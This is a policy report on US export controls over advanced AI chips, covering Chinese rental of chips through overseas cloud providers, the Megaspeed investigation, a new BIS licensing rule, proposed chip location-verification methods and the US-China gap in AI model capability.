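Export controls apply when goods, software or technical information go to another country or another user. An engineer in Beijing who rents a server in Malaysia sends it data and instructions and gets results back, but the chips stay in Malaysia. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity this way was not subject to the export regulations. It took the same position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

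The rules were much stricter for owning chips than for renting them. From late 2023, Alibaba needed a license to put H100s in its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without one and rent them all to Alibaba.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes several such deals, which were legal at the time. Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, Blackwell chips that Tencent had almost no chance of importing. Some Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years. Carnegie also counted at least 11 state-linked Chinese organizations that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

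### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has a reliable count of how much US compute China rents through the cloud. King (2026) knew of no cloud company that gave its figures to the public or the US government, so she estimated a range in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

For the upper end, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies sold from 2022 through 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left about 16 million. She then subtracted the chips that American AI developers use, which left about 11 million, and reduced this to 9 million after looking more closely at the smaller buyers. Those 9 million are all the chips available to rent worldwide, so Chinese companies could be using all of them only if nobody else were renting.

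The lower end, 670,000, is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate. She notes that ChinaTalk's simulation gave a similar result, about 1 million.

King also calculates that rentals could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%. That percentage implies China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own, which is close to Epoch AI's first count of legal imports and Huawei chips. If smuggled chips bring China's own stock to 2 million, the same rentals add only about a third.

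The Institute for Progress forecast that rentals would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. It expected all the computing power available to China to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over that period, so rented chips would account for about 43% of the growth and their share of the total would rise from 22% to 32%. The institute, which urged Washington to restrict rentals, published the forecast in October, before the new rule. The forecast is therefore a useful baseline. If Chinese companies are renting far less than 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, the rule may be part of the reason.

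Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's median figures put the share at 52%, about two-thirds of which is rented. If these estimates are roughly right, Chinese companies got more computing power from restricted chips by renting them legally than by smuggling them.

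The US government was late to study how Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that in August 2026 a government agency was still mapping the practice, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to it.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed is one of the best-known rental businesses, mainly because American officials suspect that it also smuggled chips. Grunewald, drawing on press reports, writes that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

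Renting out the chips was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Reporters found reasons to question whether Megaspeed was really a Singaporean company. Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found only two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China.

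The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

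Press accounts raise the question of whether Nvidia influenced the case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after the contact. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) reports that two House Democrats asked Lutnick to provide the department's communications by December 1.

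Nobody has established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. After an audit left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, Nvidia visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Public Trust Tracker found no public charges in the case as of December 1, a week before the new Super Micro indictment mentioned Megaspeed.

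The case also led to the brief departure of Nvidia's chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 over an affair with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). China calls the spying claims groundless. Nvidia announced on November 23 that its board had unanimously reinstated him. The board is continuing its investigation and has set up a committee on national security and export controls. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls.

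On the same day, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred. Suppliers now need a license to sell these companies anything covered by the export regulations, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The listing keeps Megaspeed from buying more American chips but lets it keep those it has. Megaspeed has said it did "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

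### Who needs a license now

BIS's new rule controls the chips that a data center rents out, but does not declare renting itself to be an export. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The data center can be in any foreign country and belong to anyone, including an American company.

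The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also covers later changes in who uses the chips. If a data center in Japan bought its chips for Japanese customers and then starts renting large numbers of them to Tencent, whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, needs a license. Exporters cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American parts does not apply.

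Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS says those without one "could face future export restrictions". It probably chose this threat because their chips are already in place, so there may be no new export to require a license for. An operator that ignored the deadline could keep renting out its old chips but might not be able to buy new ones.

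Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license for any advanced AI chips, even if they have no Chinese customers. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, but they still need a license if they plan to rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

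The examples below assume that the data centers are not linked and that no other restriction applies.

| Chips and their use | License needed under the new rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 B200s in Japan, for rent to Tencent | Yes | Far above the threshold for significant computing power |
| 500 H100s in Japan, for rent to Tencent | No | Below the threshold |
| 5,000 H100s in Japan, running product recommendations for a Chinese online store | No | Commercial recommender systems are exempt |
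| 100 H100s for a university in Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| 5,000 H100s for an American cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No | The company is American, but the exporter must report the sale |
| 5,000 H100s in Texas, for rent to Tencent | No | The chips never leave the United States |

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories in other countries. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they have good evidence otherwise. BIS gave them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country where AI chip exports require a license. Without this change, a Chinese company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips might have found it easier to have its own chips made abroad.

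### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 214 of the faster B300s.

Nvidia sells its largest Blackwell systems as racks of 72 chips. The original Blackwell chips have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so four racks total about 11.5 million, just below the threshold, and five would exceed it. B300s have a TPP of about 56,000 each, so three racks would be slightly over.

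Renting 760 H100s at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million a year. That many chips would be plenty for many businesses but few for a leading AI developer. DeepSeek's 57-day training run for V3 would have taken about five months on 760 H100s. Tencent's deal in Japan was for about 50 times the threshold.

BIS counts the computing power at a single data center, or the total across several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. A cloud company therefore cannot split a cluster of 3,000 H100s among four linked buildings and treat each as a separate rental.

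The rule is less clear about how to count several customers together. One part refers to supplying "an entity" and another to supplying "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s at the same data center, none exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the chips for Chinese customers separate from the rest, and names how to add up computing power as a key issue for public comments.

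### The first weeks

Nvidia began limiting rentals to Chinese companies shortly before BIS did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that Nvidia's partners had to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. The BIS rule is much stricter for large operators. A partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's quota, but can now rent only about 760 without a license.

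Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, after the rule took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks reportedly suspended loans for data centers with Chinese tenants, and some operators were trying to sell their chips.

Those sales could undermine the rule. Thousands of B300s reportedly came up for resale within days (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A vendor in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. If a Malaysian operator loses its Chinese tenant and sells the servers to a trader who ships them to Shenzhen, the chips end up inside China, where no American agency can find them or cut off their users. Even before the rule, Downing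 had reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, so operators have a considerable incentive to sell.

The disruption is good evidence that suppliers and lenders took the new risk seriously. But it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the rule itself caused, because Nvidia's own quota, the Megaspeed scandal and the rule all came within about two weeks of each other.

### Splitting rentals and using other chips

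A Chinese developer could respond to the rule by renting just under the threshold from each of many unconnected providers. Twenty-two data centers with 750 H100s each would supply 16,500. The chips would be too far apart to work efficiently as one training cluster, but the developer could use them to run a finished model or to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Splitting rentals among data centers would be much less useful for the whole rental market. To replace 1 million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centers, each just below the limit. They would also have to persuade that many operators not to investigate their customers, although BIS requires data centers and exporters to check who owns or controls them. The rule includes indirect access, so it also covers a company that rents chips to pass them on to a Chinese developer.

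Renting chips that the rule doesn't cover is another way around it. The rule applies only to chips that reach the existing thresholds for advanced AI chips, so a data center in Malaysia can still rent out any number of slower Nvidia cards. In the long term, it matters more whether Chinese companies will build data centers abroad with Huawei chips. BIS claims authority over those chips too, but it would have little leverage over a Chinese owner that bought nothing from American suppliers. For now, Huawei's production is so far behind Nvidia's that it has few chips to spare for data centers abroad.

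The biggest gap is in the United States itself. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Most American capacity is already in use, but a Chinese company with enough money could compete for new data centers. American courts and inspectors could at least reach chips in the United States, whereas access to a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, depends on Malaysian cooperation, but the company could still use the chips to train an advanced model.

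### Telling training from other work

The license threshold is based on how much computing power a Chinese customer can use, whatever the customer does with it, so an operator does not have to separate training from inference to know whether it needs a license. BIS gives training as its main concern, but explains that this much power could be used for "training or running" advanced models.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to apply because it depends on the type of work. A recommender is an AI model that a company has to train, and it runs on the same chips as a language model. A provider that rents out whole servers can usually see how busy they are and how much data they exchange, but often cannot see which program the customer is running.

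Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s to recommend videos, but uses them to train a language model for eight hours each night while most of its viewers are asleep. At 40,000 chip-hours a night, it could complete a training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's in about ten weeks. Changing the use without a license would break the rule, but the provider might never notice. ByteDance is the obvious difficult case, because it runs some of the world's most widely used recommendation systems and also develops language models.

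BIS could ask license applicants to describe their work, but a company that claims the exemption does not have to apply for a license. The exemption would be easier to enforce if BIS required operators to register large recommender clusters and keep records of how customers use them.

### Objections from industry

Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule, so most formal objections are still to come. Morrison Foerster expects some to concern the threshold and how BIS combines data centers. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions also have reason to dispute what BIS wrote about the legality of their earlier deals.

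Existing contracts are another problem. An operator that borrowed to build a data center for a Chinese tenant on a five-to-seven-year contract may now need a license to keep its main customer. If BIS refuses, the operator still has to repay the loan. Case-by-case review lets BIS consider such hardship, but banks deciding whether to lend can't easily predict the outcome.

Local cloud companies in the five countries have reason to complain that their American competitors can import chips without a license. BIS can answer that American companies are easier to monitor and that smuggling cases in the region justify extra checks. But whatever its purpose, the exemption helps American companies win business there.

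According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls want to keep China dependent on American computing power. Rental serves this aim better than chip sales because Beijing can block H200 imports but has less control over a Chinese company's use of chips in Malaysia.

### The case for leaving rental open

Supporters of rental argue that it gives the United States more control than a sale does. A chip in China stays there even if its owner breaks the terms of a license, whereas a cloud company can close a customer's account the same day. The provider knows how many chips a customer is using and who pays for them. The government could require providers to check customers' identities and report large rentals, and could cut off Chinese developers in a crisis. Chinese companies that expected to keep renting would also have less reason to buy smuggled chips.

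This leverage is weaker for training than for inference. Once a company has trained a model on rented chips, it can copy the weights to China in a few hours and run them on whatever chips it has, so ending the contract only prevents further training on the rented chips. Cutting off access works much better for inference, because it immediately stops the company from using those chips to serve users.

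The argument also assumes more oversight than existed before November 2026. Providers had no general duty to tell the US government about their Chinese customers. ChinaTalk argued in April that Washington needed to see into cloud companies' operations, even if it did not intend to obstruct them, because it could otherwise only guess how well the controls were working. How much the government can learn also depends on the provider. Microsoft or Google could probably show inspectors most of their chips, but officials spent more than a year trying to find out what Megaspeed had done with its chips.

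Rhodium Group modeled a compromise in which Chinese companies may rent chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. It compared this compromise with strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling and an end to H200 licenses. The figures below are the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

| | Rental through American cloud companies | Strict enforcement |
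|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if China's own chip production grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every row, but the difference is greatest if Chinese factories struggle. In 2027, strict enforcement would hold China to about 8% of the American level, below the House Select Committee's proposed limit of 10%, while the compromise would leave China at about 14%. These scenarios rest on assumptions about future policy and production. Rhodium Group also combined three measures under strict enforcement, so the results do not show how much a ban on rentals would achieve by itself.

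Rhodium Group stresses that even the compromise requires Washington to close off smuggling and unregulated rentals. Otherwise, Chinese companies could use an American cloud company for their ordinary work and a less careful provider for anything they wanted to hide. The November rule could lead to either policy, depending on how BIS handles license applications. If BIS readily grants licenses to American cloud companies and refuses most others, the result will be close to the compromise. If it refuses almost everyone, it will have banned large rentals outside the United States. BIS has promised only to consider each application on its merits.

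### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act to cover foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, whereas its November rule has to rely on the export or transfer of the chips. This power would remove the doubt about chips installed before the rule and let BIS control a Chinese company's access to chips in the United States.

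The act would let BIS write such rules, but BIS would still have to choose a threshold, decide which customers and uses to exempt, and find a way to check what customers do.

The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending. Reporters found three chip export acts in the annual defense bill, but this one was not among them.

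## Checking where chips are and who uses them

The conditions on H200 sales and the remote access rule work only if BIS can find out where chips go after a sale and who uses them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described BIS's current methods in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' reports of their own violations, and visits to buyers abroad, known as end-use checks. BIS has uncovered large smuggling schemes with these methods, but it cannot use them to determine where most exported chips are. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga told AI Frontiers that BIS had "no reliable way" to know.

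### BIS's staff and budget

In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The administration had asked for a large increase in the BIS budget for fiscal year 2027. The figures below come from his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), and a law firm's summary, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

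| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the new positions would include 290 agents and 38 engineers who can judge whether an item needs a license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). Congress may not provide the full amount. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025), but BIS got $235 million.

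The 25 officials abroad cover every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to software. If each visited one site a week, they would make about 1,250 visits a year, only some of them to data centers. In the first months of 2026, BIS approved about 35,000 H200s and comparable chips per overseas official.

BIS has also had trouble planning for growth. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. BIS spent much of the recent increase on controls against Russia and on a new office for communications supply chains. According to GAO, BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last made a bureau-wide one in 2016.

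Kessler cited the rise in penalties, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, as a sign of progress. But the settlements he described concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics. The only case he mentioned that involved AI servers was the Super Micro indictment, which had not yet led to a conviction.

### Ten methods and their ratings

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks to find ones that BIS, exporters or private auditors could start using within about a year.

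| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's site or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Location | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
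| Signal delay | Location | High | Not invasive |
| Closer checks of customers' ownership | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power supplied by cloud companies | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means that state-backed buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and professional smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. "Low" means that one moderately well-funded opponent could defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods.

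Every method rated high is for checking a chip's location. None of the listed methods is a strong check on who uses a chip or for what purpose, although military use was the reason BIS gave for the first controls. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as designing weapons, may not need much computing power.

### On-site inspections

Before an inspection, the data center sends BIS or an approved auditor its export license, a floor plan, shipping records, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the records and check the serial numbers of a random sample. They photograph the equipment and write a report, which BIS can use when it next considers a license for that company.

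If a tenth of the chips are missing, a random sample of 30 serial numbers has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 serial numbers to be 95% sure of finding one. Inspection is therefore good at catching a buyer who has sold off much of an order, but not one who has sold a few servers.

The inspectors also need an accurate list to check against. BIS's records show how many chips a company has bought over time, but most buyers don't have to keep a current inventory. Serial numbers can also be misleading, as the fake servers in the Super Micro case showed, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that working chips identify themselves using the secret digital key built into each one.

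An accurate inventory of one site doesn't show whether there are chips at sites BIS doesn't know about. International nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where they concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program.

### Random requests to return a chip

Instead of sending inspectors to the chips, BIS could have some of the chips sent to its own staff:

1. BIS sets up a register of chips, with each one's serial number and owner.
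2. It picks serial numbers at random and asks the owners to send in those chips within 24 to 48 hours.
3. The owners ship them by a major carrier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office.
4. Staff there check each chip's identity and send it back. A late or missing chip leads to an investigation.

Data centers already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. They think return requests would add little to this work, and BIS could lend owners replacements. Embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognize a fake chip.

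CSET is less confident. Of the methods it reviewed, it judged only physical inspections and signal delay to meet all four of its criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Mail-in inspections fell short on security. One difficulty is that a smuggler could fly only the few chips BIS had asked for from Shenzhen back to Malaysia, which takes a few hours. The buyer in China would still have to be willing to pull chips out of working servers at a day's notice, repeatedly. The high rating seems too generous for a well-organized network, but mail-in inspections could work against brokers who lose contact with their customers after a sale.

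### Locating a chip by signal delay

A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied. The server also times the round trip, and a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby because no signal can travel faster than light.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, it had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the sender. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 kilometers. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and the chip needs time to reply.

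Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A reply after 20 milliseconds does not prove that the chip is in China, because it could come from Hainan or from a data center with a slow connection in Johor, across the strait from Singapore.

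Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Precision is still a problem near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometers from China, and light covers the round trip in about 1 millisecond, so a server in Hanoi can rule out that a chip is in China only if the reply arrives within that time. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, acknowledges that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but recommends it because a GPS signal is easier to fake.

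Owners can hide a chip's location by slowing its replies. They can also use a fast private line to make the chip seem closer than it is if the system's estimates are based on ordinary internet speeds, though they cannot make replies travel faster than light. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify the reply times it records, and someone who extracted a chip's key could send replies in its place from another country.

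Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version for the H100. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The high estimate for the servers is about a tenth of BIS's 2026 enforcement budget.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. The result is strong within the model, but nobody has yet run a signal-delay system against real smugglers. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen warn that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. They recommend using signal delay to find suspicious chips and inspectors to follow up.

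A chip can reply to a location check only when it is switched on and connected, so the method cannot follow a chip on a ship or in a warehouse, where much of the diversion may happen. A chip that never replies could be broken, in storage or in China.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

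### Audits of cloud companies

To learn how much computing power a customer has used, an auditor can start from the provider's records. The provider collects its logs and bills for each customer and calculates:

Operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. The provider adds up all of a customer's jobs, compares the total with the hours it billed, and reports twice a year to BIS or an approved auditor.

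Seven hundred H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilization would perform about 0.72 trillion trillion operations, roughly a fifth of the total for DeepSeek's V3 training run. At 20% utilization, they would perform half as many. A provider that did not measure utilization could not distinguish the two cases, so bills alone give only a rough idea of the size of a training run.

Avellar and Grunewald wrote before BIS adopted its remote access rule, with a possible limit on total operations in mind. The rule's threshold instead depends on available speed, which is easier to check because an auditor can count the chips assigned to each Chinese customer. To catch customers who split their work among providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

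### What monitoring reveals about customers

Providers already know a good deal about their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the types of chips customers rent, the hours they use them, how the chips connect, and how much power and network capacity they use. A provider can monitor all of this without reading a customer's data or code.

The records can still reveal commercial secrets. A sudden rise in use across thousands of closely linked chips suggests that a company is training a large model, and the length of the run gives some indication of the model's size. A Malaysian provider that reported this to the US government would be telling a foreign government about its customers' plans, which might breach customer contracts or local law.

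Software can also estimate what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari reports that such programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, false alarms could be common. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 customers were training models and the program was wrong 5% of the time for both groups, it would correctly flag about 48 customers and wrongly flag about 48 others. BIS might then have to examine the private work of many companies that had done nothing wrong. Researchers have not systematically tested how well the programs work when customers try to disguise their activity.

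Checking location by signal delay intrudes much less on privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says they protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". This is a fair description of what the chip sends, since its reply contains nothing about the program it is running. A central register of every chip's owner and location would be more sensitive. CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the servers that receive the replies, partly to avoid conflicts of interest.

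### Nvidia's software and the dispute over backdoors

Nvidia already has some of the technology. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country the chips are in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing location checks based on signal delay to its servers, and that Blackwell chips are expected to get them first. Customers choose whether to install the software, so smugglers could leave it out, though honest data centers could use it to show that their chips are in place.

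Making such checks compulsory is more contentious. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports them, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

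Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hidden access or a remote off switch would give hackers a way into every chip. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

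A location check does not have to give anyone control over a chip, since the chip only signs a number and sends it back. But Chinese buyers cannot easily confirm that the software does nothing else. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments. Such devices can follow a chip in transit, which measuring signal delay cannot do. However, they also give Beijing another reason to tell companies to buy Huawei's chips, a drawback for officials who want China to depend on American technology.

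The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the opposite effect in other countries. If BIS could see that chips stayed where they should, it could approve more exports to places it now considers risky.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to tell whether someone has diverted them.

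That version leaves the choice of method to Commerce. Signal delay, inspections and companies' own statements would all qualify, though the statements would add little to what exporters already certify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without saying that they must be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips to fill the racks. CSET favors starting with a flexible rule so that companies can try different methods before BIS decides whether to prescribe one.

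The act is one of the three chip measures in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed as of December 9. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributed much of the new support for these measures to questions about Huang and Nvidia's compliance. The bill would also oblige Commerce to require licenses for remote access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), which cites former US official Chris McGuire on the bill's contents. If the bill becomes law, BIS could no longer drop its November requirement entirely on its own.

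### What regular checks could measure

With a register of chips and regular checks, BIS could calculate the share of exported chips confirmed to be in permitted locations. Suppose that American companies have exported 1 million chips and that checks in the past month confirmed 900,000 of them were in permitted locations. If the owners can show that another 60,000 are in transit, in storage or under repair, the remaining 40,000, or 4%, are unaccounted for.

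BIS could also measure how long it takes to notice that a chip is missing. If it inspected each site once every two years, a chip that disappeared at a random time would go unnoticed for a year on average. With reports twice a year, the average would be three months. Daily signals could cut the average to a few days, which leaves time to rule out ordinary breakdowns. The delay matters because a company can train a large model in two or three months.

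These figures would also depend on someone being responsible for each chip. Exporters are generally not liable for resales they had no reason to suspect. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia's business allowed it to grow without knowing where its chips ended up. CSET proposes that one body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, track each chip's intended location even after the chip changes hands.

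BIS does not publish the share of exported chips confirmed to be where they should be or the average time to detect a missing one, and it has no central register it could use to calculate either. The nearest public example is Nvidia's partial count of Megaspeed's chips, which covered a single customer and became public only because officials were already investigating Megaspeed.

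## The gap between American and Chinese AI models

Anyone can test the AI models that Chinese companies release, whereas nobody can yet check where most exported AI chips are. *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI* (Miller, 2025) uses the quality of those models as one of three measures of the controls, along with China's ability to make chips and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. Model tests can show, to within a few months, how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, but not how much of that gap the controls caused.

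### How to calculate a gap in months

To calculate the capability gap, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finds the date when an American model first reached that score. The gap is the time since then.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time gap for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier.

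The size of the gap depends on the date of the comparison. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the same model was only 64 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so measuring it only on release dates gives a lower figure than averaging over the whole period.

Epoch AI measures the gap for each day since 2023 and takes the average. It finds the best Chinese model's score that day on its combined index, then calculates how long it had been since the best American model at the time scored at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 through 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4 for the first time.

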